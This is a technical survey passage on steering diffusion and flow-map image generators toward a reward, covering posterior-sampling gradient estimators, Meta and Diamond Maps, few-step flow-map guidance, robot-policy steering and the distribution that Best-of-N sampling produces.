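*Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) found significant errors in guidance from point estimates and proposed averaging over several random samples from a Gaussian instead. The Gaussian is centred at the posterior mean, and the user picks its variance by hand. This removes the bias for any reward if the true posterior is Gaussian and the variance is right, but it can increase the error if the posterior has several modes. In the example with $r(x)=x^2$, a Gaussian of fixed variance $v$ multiplies the false gradient by $1/(1-2v)$, so $v=0.1$ raises it from 1.45 to 1.82. The expected exponentiated reward under this Gaussian is infinite when $v$ is 0.5 or more, which includes the true posterior variance at this state, 0.79.

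### Averaging over draws from the posterior

True draws from the posterior avoid this problem. Let $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$ be independent draws from $p_{1|t}(\cdot\mid x)$, and give each one the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r(x^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j} e^{r(x^{(j)})}}.$$

The gradient-free estimator, which Potaptchik and colleagues adapted from Tilt Matching, replaces the reward-weighted posterior mean with a weighted sample average:

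$$\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x) = \frac{\beta_t}{\alpha_t^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,x^{(i)} - D_t(x)\Big).$$

It needs only the reward's value at each draw, so the reward can be a black box, such as a simulator or a yes-or-no test.

The gradient-based estimator requires a differentiable reward and a differentiable way of producing the draws. Suppose a function $\Phi(\epsilon;t,x)$ turns random noise $\epsilon$ into a draw from the posterior. Holding the noise fixed and differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

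$$\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x) = \nabla_x\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{r(\Phi(\epsilon_i;t,x))}\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,\nabla_x\, r\big(\Phi(\epsilon_i;t,x)\big).$$

DPS is the special case with one draw and $\Phi = D_t$.

Both estimators converge to the true gradient as $N$ grows, given suitable regularity conditions, but both are biased at any finite $N$. Each is a ratio of two sample averages, and the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. When a high-reward draw happens to appear, it raises the numerator and the denominator together, which damps its influence. The toy case with a reward of 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$ shows the size of the effect for the gradient-free estimator at $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$:

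| Draws per estimate | Average estimated correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.36 |
| 4 | −0.63 |
| 32 | −0.89 |
| Exact value | −0.92 |

With one draw the weight is always 1, so the reward has no influence on the estimate. The gradient-based estimator still uses the reward's slope when $N=1$, which makes it more useful with few draws. Even at 32 draws, where the bias in the table is only 0.04, individual estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.4.

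Potaptchik and colleagues prove that the bias and variance of the gradient-based estimator both shrink in proportion to $1/N$. A sampler that takes $K$ steps uses fresh draws at each step, so the random errors partly cancel along the trajectory, but the bias does not. In their bound on the squared distance between the steered and ideal trajectories, the variance contributes a term proportional to $1/(NK)$ and the bias a term proportional to $1/N^2$. The bound's constant grows exponentially with dimension, so the bound is of little use for estimating how many draws an image needs.

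The value gradient is hardest to estimate when very good endings are rare. Suppose one ending in a thousand has a reward of 7 and the rest have a reward of 0. Since $e^7$ is about 1,100, that one ending accounts for roughly half of the reward-weighted mean, but 32 draws miss it 97% of the time. *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth et al.) describes this as a general limit on inference-time alignment, because the variance of the estimates can become very large if the base model rarely produces high-reward samples.

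The gradient-based estimator can also fail when $\Phi$ does not vary smoothly with $x$. In the toy case, a perfect $\Phi$ that increases with the noise returns $-1$ when $\epsilon$ is below about $-0.62$ and $+1$ otherwise. A small change in $x$ moves this threshold but leaves the output the same for almost every draw of $\epsilon$. The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $x$ is therefore 0 for almost every draw, and the estimator returns 0 for every reward. This is the correct gradient for $r(x)=x^2$ but not for the reward in the table. The convergence proof rules this case out by assuming that the derivative of $\Phi$ exists and is bounded. Continuous data with well-separated clusters may cause a milder form of the problem, in which most draws give a small gradient and a few give a huge one.

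### Simulating the rest of the trajectory

The direct way to draw from the posterior is to start at the noisy state $x$ and run the base model's memoryless SDE to the end, once for each draw. Potaptchik and colleagues call these simulations inner rollouts because they run inside each step of the main sampler. If the main sampler takes 250 steps and runs 32 rollouts of 50 steps at each of them, the rollouts alone need 400,000 network evaluations, while ordinary sampling needs 250.

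ODEs usually need fewer steps than SDEs, but the base model's ODE can't sample the posterior because it leads from $x$ to only one endpoint. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a different ODE whose endpoints are random draws from the posterior. It starts from fresh Gaussian noise $\bar x_0$, the only source of randomness, and runs in its own inner time $s$ while $x$ and $t$ stay fixed as conditions.

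The ODE needs no new network. At inner time $s$, the inner state $\bar x_s$ is a second noisy measurement of the clean sample that lies behind $x$. Dividing $x$ by $\beta_t$ gives an estimate of the clean sample with variance $1/q_t$, where $q_t=\beta_t^2/\alpha_t^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing $\bar x_s$ by $\beta_s$ gives another, with variance $1/q_s$. The best way to combine them is the weighted average

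$$S = \frac{q_t\,(x/\beta_t) + q_s\,(\bar x_s/\beta_s)}{q_t+q_s}.$$

Statisticians call $S$ a sufficient statistic, because it contains everything that the two measurements reveal about the clean sample. It is as informative as one noisy state at the later time $t^*$ where $q_{t^*}=q_t+q_s$. The pretrained network already handles such states, so one evaluation gives the mean endpoint, $D_{t^*}(\beta_{t^*}S)$. On the straight line, the inner velocity is the remaining distance to that mean divided by the remaining time:

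$$\bar b_s(\bar x_s;t,x) = \frac{D_{t^*}(\beta_{t^*}S)-\bar x_s}{1-s}.$$

In the toy case, suppose $x=0.25$ at $t=0.5$ and the inner state is $-0.6$ at $s=0.5$. Both signal-to-noise ratios are 1, so $t^*$ is about 0.59 and $S=-0.35$. The mean endpoint is now $-0.60$, so the probability of $-1$ is 0.80, up from 0.27 given $x$ alone. Some other starting noises would lead the inner state towards $+1$. Across many starts, 27% of the trajectories end at $-1$, which matches the probability given $x$ alone.

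The same construction can stop at an intermediate time and produce a random next state instead of a finished sample. The user can choose how strongly that state correlates with the current one. Methods that steer by selecting among several candidate samples need such random transitions. Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues report that these transitions generate images about as well as ordinary ODE sampling.

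GLASS rollouts still take a lot of computation, because every draw requires solving an ODE. They also sample the posterior poorly with very few steps. On the straight line, a single Euler step from $s=0$ gives $\bar x_0 + (D_t(x)-\bar x_0) = D_t(x)$, so a one-step rollout returns the posterior mean whatever the starting noise and has the full bias of DPS. The gradient-based estimator would also have to differentiate through the whole rollout, which Potaptchik and colleagues consider impractical for repeated steering or fine-tuning because of the memory and computation required.

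### Training a network to draw in one step

An ordinary flow map would avoid the rollout, but it is deterministic, so in the toy case it always returns $+1$ from $x=0.25$. The estimated value gradient is then 0, even if $-1$ carries a reward and the true correction is $-0.92$.

Potaptchik and colleagues instead compress the inner ODE, which runs from fresh noise to a posterior draw. Their Meta Flow Map is a stochastic flow map $X_{s,u}(\bar x;t,x)$ that jumps from inner time $s$ to inner time $u$, with the noisy state $x$ and its time $t$ as extra inputs. A draw from the posterior is $X_{0,1}(\epsilon;t,x)$ with Gaussian $\epsilon$. The draw takes one evaluation and is differentiable in $x$, so $X_{0,1}$ can serve as $\Phi$ in the gradient-based estimator.

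The network predicts an average velocity $\hat v_{s,u}$, and the jump is $\bar x+(u-s)\,\hat v_{s,u}(\bar x;t,x)$. Training combines two losses. The diagonal loss covers $s=u$, where the average velocity has to equal the instantaneous one. To train from data, draw one data item $I_1$ and two independent noise vectors, and mix them into two noisy versions of the same item, $I_t=\alpha_tI_0+\beta_tI_1$ and $\bar I_s=\alpha_s\bar I_0+\beta_sI_1$. The loss is

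$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\hat v_{s,s}(\bar I_s;t,I_t)-\tfrac{d}{ds}\bar I_s\Big\|^2\,ds\,dt.$$

This works because, given $I_t=x$, $I_1$ is a draw from the posterior at $x$. Each training image is therefore a posterior sample for its own noised version, so we don't need to simulate a trajectory.

The consistency loss trains the longer jumps. It can use the two-jump rule for ordinary flow maps, or compare the derivative of a jump with the instantaneous velocity. Training from data requires using the network's own current predictions as targets for this loss, which can make training unstable.

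A pretrained flow model offers more stable targets. If the starting noise is Gaussian, the GLASS formula turns the pretrained drift into the inner velocity for any $x$ and $t$. This velocity is exact for the distribution the pretrained model has learned, and Potaptchik and colleagues use it in both losses. The diagonal loss can then reach zero in principle, whereas training from data leaves random variation in the targets.

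They trained both versions on ImageNet at 256 × 256 resolution, starting from a deterministic flow map called DMF-XL/2+. The extra inputs raised the parameter count from 675 million to 683 million. Training took 100,000 iterations, compared with 4 million for the original flow model. The table gives the FID of ordinary generated images.

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
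| Meta Flow Map, trained with a teacher | 3.72 | 2.40 | 1.97 | 2.45 |
| Meta Flow Map, trained from data | 4.18 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 4.41 |
| DMF-XL/2+, deterministic | 2.16 | 1.64 | 1.51 | not reported |

So the teacher helps, but the stochastic maps, which can make random draws, still produce somewhat worse images than the deterministic map. Their image quality also drops when the number of steps goes from four to eight. The multi-step sampler draws a clean image, adds noise to reach the next time, and repeats, so errors from each long jump can accumulate.

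Holderrieth and colleagues developed the same kind of network at the same time and call it a Posterior Diamond Map. They train it by distilling the GLASS velocity. To reduce the accumulated error when moving from time $t$ to a later time $t'$, they stop the inner flow at the inner time $s^*$ where $q_{s^*}=q_{t'}-q_t$, then combine the inner state with $x$ through the sufficient statistic. This samples from the same distribution as a step of the memoryless SDE without first jumping all the way to a clean image. On the face dataset CelebA, the FID at 20 steps was 8.44, compared with 17.07 for repeatedly denoising and adding noise. On ImageNet the figures were 12.01 and 14.39, and both methods did worse at 20 steps than at one.

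### Testing the learned posteriors

Generating good images from pure noise doesn't show that a network draws correctly from the posterior at a given noisy state. Both groups tested this by noising real images, making one posterior draw for each, and computing the FID of the draws against real images. Holderrieth and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| Time $t$ of the noisy image | Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
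|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | GLASS rollout | 213.6 | 86.2 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | Posterior Diamond Map | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | GLASS rollout | 18.7 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | Posterior Diamond Map | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The one-step GLASS figure at $t=0.1$ is huge, as expected from blurry posterior means. With eight steps, the gap between GLASS and the trained map at $t=0.1$ almost closes. The trained map's main advantage is therefore at one or two evaluations, where differentiating through the draw is also practical. Potaptchik and colleagues made a similar comparison with 50,000 noised images, and their map beat GLASS rollouts at every noise level and number of evaluations they tried.

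However, a good FID does not show that the draws have the right spread. A perfect deterministic flow map would also score well on this test, because its outputs as a whole follow the data distribution, even though it gives only one output per noisy image.

A second test by Potaptchik and colleagues is more relevant to steering. They noised images of tabby cats and estimated the value of each noisy state, using ImageReward with a prompt asking for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat. The reference value came from 200 SDE rollouts of 200 steps each. They then made estimates that took less compute, using 200 draws from either the Meta Flow Map or GLASS, and computed their correlation with the reference across images. The Meta Flow Map had the higher correlation in every setting, and its lead was largest at one evaluation per draw. This is good evidence that it ranks noisy states correctly,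 at least for one class and one prompt. But correlation does not detect errors in scale, and the test did not measure the gradient of the value.

Two smaller experiments test the gradient estimates by examining the samples they produce. The first used MNIST handwritten digits and a classifier-based reward whose target was 40% nines, 20% each of fives and sevens, and 10% each of ones and threes. Potaptchik and colleagues generated 4,096 steered samples per method and compared the class proportions with the target. DPS produced far too many nines, the same kind of failure as in the calculation with 90% of the data at one point. With Meta Flow Map draws, both estimators came closer to the target as the number of draws increased, and the gradient-based one was significantly more accurate.

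In the second experiment, the data came from a mixture of three Gaussians in the plane and the reward was the log-likelihood of a noisy linear measurement, so the exact target has a formula. DPS again put too much probability on the largest mode, and both estimators beat it with as few as two or four draws. This time the gradient-free estimator did better. With 128 draws, its sliced Wasserstein distance from the target (a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are) was 0.29, compared with 0.51 for the gradient-based estimator and 2.49 for the unsteered model.

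The ranking of the two estimators thus reversed between two dimensions and the 784 pixels of a digit. Potaptchik and colleagues say that the gradient-free estimator scales poorly to high dimensions, and it did far worse in their ImageNet steering experiments. A weighted average of 32 images can only point towards combinations of those images, while the reward's gradient can indicate changes that none of them contains. Using the gradient takes more computation. If each network or reward evaluation counts as one unit and each backward pass as two, a steering step with $N$ draws takes $1+4N$ units with the gradient and $1+2N$ without it.

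### Making an ordinary flow map random

Training a stochastic flow map is an extra expense, and ordinary flow maps are already available for several large image models. Holderrieth and colleagues' second design, the Weighted Diamond Map, makes an ordinary flow map random at inference time. It adds noise to $x$ to take it back from time $t$ to an earlier time $t'$:

$$x' = \frac{\beta_{t'}}{\beta_t}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha_{t'}^2-\frac{\beta_{t'}^2}{\beta_t^2}\alpha_t^2}\;\epsilon.$$

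The flow map then takes $x'$ directly to the endpoint $z=X_{t',1}(x')$. Different noise gives different endpoints, but their distribution is not the posterior. In the toy case with $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$, going back to $t'=0.3$ makes 41% of the endpoints $-1$, compared with 27% under the posterior.

Importance weights correct the proportions. The log of each ending's weight is, up to a constant,

$$r(z) - \frac{\|x-\beta_t z\|^2}{2\alpha_t^2} + \log\frac{p_{t'}(x')}{p_{t'}(x)} + \tfrac12\|\epsilon\|^2.$$

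The second term penalises an ending $z$ that could not plausibly have produced $x$ when noised. The last two correct for drawing $x'$ near $x$ instead of from the base model's full distribution at time $t'$. The density ratio has no direct formula, but integrating the score along the line from $x$ to $x'$ gives it. The value gradient is then the weighted average of

$$\nabla_x\Big[r(z)-\frac{\|x-\beta_t z\|^2}{2\alpha_t^2}\Big] + \frac{\beta_{t'}}{\beta_t}\nabla\log p_{t'}(x') - \nabla\log p_t(x).$$

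Given a perfect flow map and exact scores, both this estimator and one based on true posterior draws converge to the true gradient as the number of draws grows. This estimator may need more draws, however, because its weights vary with the correction terms as well as the rewards, whereas the weights with a Posterior Diamond Map vary only with the rewards. The added variation can leave a few draws with nearly all the weight. Holderrieth and colleagues expect a perfectly trained Posterior Diamond Map to be more efficient at inference time, but they leave the comparison as an open theoretical question.

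In its high-resolution image experiments, Weighted Diamond Maps used only $r(z)$ in the weights, because the likelihood and score terms grow with the dimension of the image representation and overwhelmed the reward. It kept all three parts of the gradient (reward, likelihood and score), but rescaled each to length 1 and multiplied their sum by a fixed factor of 20. With these changes, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to converge to the true value gradient as the number of draws grows. The weights no longer correct for drawing endings from the wrong distribution, and the length of each part no longer depends on how strongly the reward responds to a change in $x$. The method's gains on GenEval therefore show that a heuristic version works, but they do not test the exact estimator.

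## Steering by adding the gradient during sampling

Any of these estimators can be used in an ordinary sampling loop. The loop below follows the ODE sampler of Potaptchik and colleagues, with $K$ steps of length $h=1/K$ and $N$ posterior draws per step.

1. Start from Gaussian noise $x$ at $t=0$.
2. Evaluate the pretrained network at $x$ to get the base drift $b_t(x)$.
3. Draw $N$ endpoints from the posterior at $x$ and score each one with the reward.
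4. Turn the scores into an estimate $\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x)$.
5. Move to $x + h\big(b_t(x) + \eta_t\,\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x)\big)$ and advance $t$ by $h$.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $t=1$.

In the toy case with a reward of 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$, suppose $K=50$ and the sampler is at $x=0.25$ when $t=0.5$. The base drift alone would move it to 0.258, but adding the exact correction moves it to 0.24, slightly towards the rewarded point.

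A Meta Flow Map can do steps 2 and 3 by itself. At outer time 0 the posterior is the whole data distribution, so the inner velocity conditioned at time 0 is the ordinary drift $b_t(x)$. In their ImageNet experiments, Holderrieth and colleagues instead use a large flow model for the drift and a posterior map about one fifth its size for the draws. They also keep $t$ between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid the infinite coefficients at the ends.

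The SDE version of the loop adds the score term and fresh noise at each step, and uses $\sigma_t^2\,\widehat{\nabla V_t}$ as its correction.

### What the loop needs and what the user sets

A steered sampler needs the reward model every time it generates an image. The gradient-free estimator uses only the reward model's scores, while the gradient-based estimator also needs the reward's derivative with respect to the image. Large image models usually work on a compressed representation, so the derivative has to pass back through the decoder that turns this representation into pixels, then through the network that made the draw.

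The user chooses the reward multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the target distribution, and the numbers $K$ and $N$, which control how accurately the sampler approximates it. Gradient-based steering uses $1+4N$ evaluation units per step, so 250 steps take 1,250 units with $N=1$ draw per step and 32,250 units with $N=32$.

The user can also apply guidance during only part of the trajectory. In the exact theory, every step needs a correction, but the early and middle steps determine most of an image's content, and skipping guidance at the other steps saves a lot of computation. The best range of steps depends on the model and the reward, so people find it by trial and error.

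### How close the samples come to the target

The KL bound that Potaptchik and colleagues prove for the SDE sampler with the gradient-based estimator has a counterpart for the Wasserstein distance $W_2$. If $\hat p_1$ is the distribution of the sampler's output, then

$$W_2(\hat p_1, p^*) \le C\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\frac1N\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_1\,\|\,p^*) \le C\Big(\frac1K+\frac1N\Big),$$

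where $C$ does not depend on $K$ or $N$. The distance $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to become samples from the other, under the best possible pairing.

The Wasserstein proof compares the steered trajectory with an ideal one driven by the same Brownian motion. Finite steps contribute $1/\sqrt K$ to the bound and the estimator's bias contributes $1/N$, while its random error partly cancels from step to step. The KL proof adds up the squared drift error along the whole path. Squared errors cannot cancel, so the $1/N$ in the KL bound comes from the estimator's variance. The KL proof also requires a noisy sampler, but Potaptchik and colleagues say a comparable Wasserstein bound holds for the ODE.

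Besides the limits on the noise level described earlier, the proof needs three fairly restrictive conditions:

- The reward and its gradient are bounded. This excludes the worked Gaussian example, where $r(x)=x$, and the squared-error rewards of inverse problems.
- The stochastic flow map is perfectly trained, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is bounded.
- The corrected drift changes smoothly in space and time. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the score becomes infinite at $t=1$, so the result covers only a sampler that stops slightly early. The Wasserstein bound then gains a term for the noise that remains.

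Even where the conditions hold, $C$ depends exponentially on the dimension, partly because a small error early in sampling can grow along the rest of the trajectory. The proof bounds this growth with Grönwall's lemma, which gives a factor exponential in how sharply the drift varies.

A 256 × 256 ImageNet picture has about 4,000 numbers in its compressed form, so its dimension $d$ is about 4,000. Even if $C$ were as small as $e^{d/100}$, it would be about $6\times10^{17}$, and the KL bound would fall below 1 only with more than that many draws at every step. The theorem still establishes that the sampler converges to the right distribution, and how fast the error falls once $K$ and $N$ are large.

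### The ImageNet experiment

Potaptchik and colleagues steered their ImageNet model towards a "high-quality, high-resolution photograph of a tabby cat". The model takes only a class label, which they set to tabby cat, so they gave the prompt to the reward model instead. They used ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn as the reward, with $\lambda$ at 1, 2.5 and 5. They generated 128 images per method with 250 ODE steps and compared the average rewards.

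The main baseline was Best-of-$N$, which generates many images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gradient-based steering with a single draw per step scored higher than Best-of-1000 on all three reward models. By the paper's count, Best-of-1000 used 251,000 units of compute, about 200 times as much as steering with one draw. Using more draws per step raised the reward further. Steering also beat DPS when both used the same amount of compute.

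A sampler could get these scores by exploiting flaws in one reward model. To check, Potaptchik and colleagues scored the steered images with the two models that had not guided them. Those scores did not fall, and in many cases they rose substantially. Images steered with HPSv2 beat Best-of-1000 on PickScore, and images steered with PickScore beat it on HPSv2. A flaw peculiar to one model is therefore an unlikely explanation, though all three could share a weakness. The experiment also covers only one class and one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often steering would succeed on varied requests.

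The result is also weaker evidence about the tilted distribution than it seems. The estimated corrections were much larger than the base drift, and following them accurately would have taken much smaller time steps. Potaptchik and colleagues therefore rescaled every correction to the length of the base drift:

$$\hat b^*_t(x) = b_t(x) + \|b_t(x)\|\,\frac{\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x)}{\|\widehat{\nabla V_t}(x)\|}.$$

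They point out that rescaling changes the correction's size but not its direction. However, most of the information about $\lambda$ is in the size. With one draw, the estimate is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the reward, so rescaling cancels $\lambda$. With more draws, $\lambda$ affects only the draws' relative weights.

In the worked Gaussian example, where the target is $N(1,1)$, the ODE with the rescaled correction doubles every positive starting value and halves every negative one. The output has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 1.33, where both should be 1, and half of it is below zero, compared with 16% of the target. Working in one dimension exaggerates the error, because the drift there is often close to zero, but $\lambda$ is lost in the same way with images. The ImageNet experiment therefore shows that steering raises reward with little compute, while the evidence that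 it can reach the right distribution comes from the small experiments on digits and Gaussian mixtures.

### When extra draws help

Holderrieth and colleagues tested Posterior Diamond Maps on a harder inverse problem, restoring ImageNet images after a 32-fold reduction in resolution. They compared DPS, guidance through an ordinary flow map, and their method with either one draw per step or a tuned schedule of draws. The table shows LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the restored image and the original (lower is better).

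| Method | 12 evaluations | 72 | 144 | 288 | 1,008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 0.768 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.629 |
| Ordinary flow map | 0.716 | 0.622 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.638 |
| Posterior Diamond Map, one draw | 0.747 | 0.625 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Posterior Diamond Map, tuned draws | 0.773 | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.606 |

With a small budget, the ordinary flow map is best and extra draws waste evaluations. With a large budget, DPS and the ordinary flow map get worse, while the method with extra draws continues to improve. This would be expected if DPS and the ordinary flow map have a bias that more steps cannot remove. However, the gaps are small, the test used 64 images, each entry is the best result over several settings, and these experiments also rescaled the correction to the length of the base drift.

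### Weighted Diamond Maps on text-to-image models

Weighted Diamond Maps need no new training, so Holderrieth and colleagues could apply them to two existing high-resolution models: SANA-Sprint, a fast model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, a much larger image generator. The reward was a weighted sum of scores from ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They evaluated the images with GenEval, which they did not use for guidance.

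| Model and method | GenEval | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| with Best-of-N | 0.79 | 15 |
| with ReNO | 0.81 | 30 |
| with Weighted Diamond Maps | 0.83 | 10 |
| FLUX flow map | 0.57 | 11 |
| with flow map guidance | 0.74 | 46 |
| with Best-of-N | 0.75 | 703 |
| with Weighted Diamond Maps | 0.79 | 483 |

ReNO improves the starting noise by gradient ascent on the reward. Flow map guidance follows the reward gradient at the single endpoint that an ordinary flow map predicts. Holderrieth and colleagues took the SANA-Sprint baselines from earlier work, so those timings are less comparable than the FLUX timings.

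On the FLUX flow map, generating an image takes $n+2\,g\,mc$ network evaluations, where $n$ is the number of sampling steps, $g$ the number of guided steps and $mc$ the number of draws per guided step. Each draw takes two evaluations, one for the endpoint and one for the score. The best setting was $n=25$, $g=10$ and $mc=64$, which takes 1,305 evaluations, compared with 25 for the unguided model. SANA-Sprint predicts the endpoint directly, and the score follows from that prediction by arithmetic, so an image takes only $n+g\,mc$ evaluations.

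The FLUX score kept rising up to 64 draws, but SANA-Sprint gained little after four. With five guided steps, SANA-Sprint's GenEval score was 0.801 with one draw, 0.827 with four and 0.829 with 32. Guiding between $t=0.05$ and $t=0.25$ worked better than spreading the same five steps out to $t=0.45$, which scored 0.816. On FLUX, adding back too little noise before each draw left the endpoints nearly identical and adding too much damaged the image, especially when the sampler guided almost every step.

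The gains on FLUX varied by skill. The score for giving each object the right colour rose from 0.31 to 0.76, but the score for relative positions rose only from 0.15 to 0.25, below the 0.30 that Best-of-N reached. Perhaps the reward models score positions inaccurately, or the base model gets positions right too rarely for steering to help much.

Some of the improvement comes from selection, because the method returns the highest-reward image among all the endpoints it predicted along the way. Holderrieth and colleagues applied the same rule to the baselines, so the comparison is fair, but the table does not isolate the effect of the gradient. Using a better base model can also raise the score more than steering does. In the same evaluation, the image generator Qwen-Image scored 0.87 in 35 seconds without guidance.

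### Few-step guidance without the tilted target

If practical steering departs this far from the exact correction, a simpler goal might serve as well. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, drop the tilted distribution and ask how to improve one deterministic trajectory. They add a control $u_t$ to the base ODE and choose it to maximise

$$r(x_1) - \int_0^1 \frac{\|u_t\|^2}{2\lambda}\,dt$$

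from a given starting noise. Here $\lambda$ sets the price of leaving the base trajectory, and it isn't on the same scale as the reward multiplier.

The exact solution depends on where the controlled trajectory will end, which nobody knows during sampling. Huang and colleagues replace that endpoint with the one the uncontrolled flow map predicts:

$$u_t(x) = \lambda\,\nabla X_{t,1}(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla r\big(X_{t,1}(x)\big).$$

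The formula jumps to the end, computes how the picture there should change, and carries that change back to the present state. Its error is of order $\lambda^2$ when $\lambda$ is small. For any $\lambda$, it is also the best correction for a sampler that can intervene only during the next instant. On the straight line, a single Euler step to the end gives the posterior mean, so replacing the flow map with that step turns the formula into DPS. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that DPS is better understood as a crude form of this greedy control than as an approximation to the value gradient.

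The Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG) algorithm alternates between a flow-map jump to the next time and one or more gradient steps there. After a chosen stopping time, one last jump finishes the image. FMRG-J differentiates through the flow map, which suppresses changes that would make the image less realistic. FMRG-E skips this differentiation and uses the reward's gradient at the endpoint directly, which saves memory but can produce artefacts when the reward is complicated.

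All the methods in the next table use a FLUX flow map and the same kind of combined reward as the Diamond Maps experiment.

| Method | GenEval | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided flow map | 0.668 | 8 |
| ReNO | 0.716 | 58 |
| Best-of-N | 0.758 | 128 |
| Flow map trajectory tilting | 0.771 | 1,400 |
| FMRG-J | 0.770 | 20 |
| FMRG-J | 0.800 | 100 |

FMRG-J thus needs 70 times fewer evaluations to match flow map trajectory tilting, which steers many samples together towards the tilted distribution. FMRG-E needed as few as three evaluations to be competitive on inverse problems such as deblurring.

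FMRG scored 0.800 on GenEval with 100 evaluations, while Weighted Diamond Maps scored 0.79 with 1,305. But Weighted Diamond Maps gained more over its baseline, because the unguided flow map scored 0.57 in its paper and 0.668 in FMRG's. Huang and colleagues ran GenEval at 512 × 512 with a flow map distilled for that resolution, which may explain part of the difference. On this evidence, FMRG seems to need far fewer evaluations, but a fair ranking would need both methods on the same checkpoint.

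The simpler goal reduces diversity. Huang and colleagues solve a case with Gaussian data and the reward $-(x-a)^2$, which favours samples near $a$. If the data have variance 1 and $\lambda=1$, tilting reduces the variance to 0.33, exact control to 0.058 and greedy control to 0.002. Part of this gap arises only because $\lambda$ has different meanings across the methods. A fairer comparison tunes each method to move the mean the same distance, say two thirds of the way to $a$. The tilted distribution then has a variance of 1/3, while both forms of control give 1/9 because they move every sample the same fraction of the way to $a$.

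Stopping guidance early counteracts the excess. In the Gaussian case, it has exactly the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$. In the image experiments with preference rewards, stopping at $t=0.25$ improved GenEval scores at every budget, while guiding to the end produced visible artefacts. The best guidance window for SANA-Sprint also ended at $t=0.25$.

The missing diversity matters little to someone who wants one attractive picture, but it matters to someone who wants the range of clean images consistent with a blurred photograph, in the right proportions. A deterministic flow map can miss some possibilities entirely, as it does in the toy case.

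Huang and colleagues reply that sampling the tilted distribution is computationally intractable even for some simple rewards, so a method that claims to target it may not sample from it. Later work has kept the target. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) defines steering by it, and *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026) argues that guidance through a single predicted endpoint is biased and hard to use with non-differentiable rewards.

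### Steering robot policies

The same loop can steer robots whose control policies are flow models that generate actions instead of images. In *QPILOTS* (2026), the reward is a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out in the long run, and its gradient corrects every denoising step. One variant uses posterior draws from a Meta Flow Map, and the other uses the posterior mean, which takes less compute. Both outperformed earlier steering methods and methods that train the policy against the critic, with 90% aggregate success over 50 simulated tasks in the benchmark OGBench. The success of the posterior-mean variant suggests that posterior draws are not always worth the extra compute. *Aligning Flow Map Policies with Optimal Q-Guidance* (2026) avoids training a stochastic map. It adds noise back to a proposed action and runs the ordinary flow map again, which gives a new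 action to improve using the critic.

In *QPILOTS*, the strength of the correction must still be tuned by hand for each domain, and for each task on the robot benchmark LIBERO. In the exact theory, $\eta_t$ determines the strength at every step once the reward and $\lambda$ are fixed, so no tuning is needed.

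## Steering by weighting and selecting samples

Many useful rewards have no gradient. Uehara and colleagues give examples from molecular design, where the reward often comes from a physics simulation or from a learned model that takes non-differentiable chemical descriptors. The gradient-free estimator can handle such rewards, but it scales poorly to high dimensions. Another option is to leave the drift unchanged, generate several candidates and use the reward to decide which ones to keep.

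### What Best-of-N samples from

Best-of-$N$ makes this choice once, when the samples are finished. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a base sample scores at most $s$, and suppose that ties never happen. A sample $x$ wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $F(r(x))^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be the winner, so the output has density

$$p_{\text{BoN}}(x) = N\,F(r(x))^{N-1}\,p_{\text{base}}(x),$$

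a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states in more general form. Since $F^{N-1} = e^{(N-1)\log F}$, this is also a tilted distribution, but for the reward $\log F(r(x))$ with multiplier $N-1$. Only the ranking of the samples matters, so doubling every reward changes nothing.

In the worked Gaussian example, where the base is $N(0,1)$ and $r(x)=x$, Best-of-10 samples have a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The tilted distribution with the same average reward has a standard deviation of 1, so its samples are more varied. It is also closer to the base model, with a KL divergence from it of 1.18, compared with 1.40 for Best-of-10.

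The figure of 1.40 comes from the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is exact when there are no ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can be far too high for discrete outputs. With the two pictures from earlier, Best-of-4 returns the striking one 34% of the time. Its true divergence is 0.22, but the formula gives 0.64.

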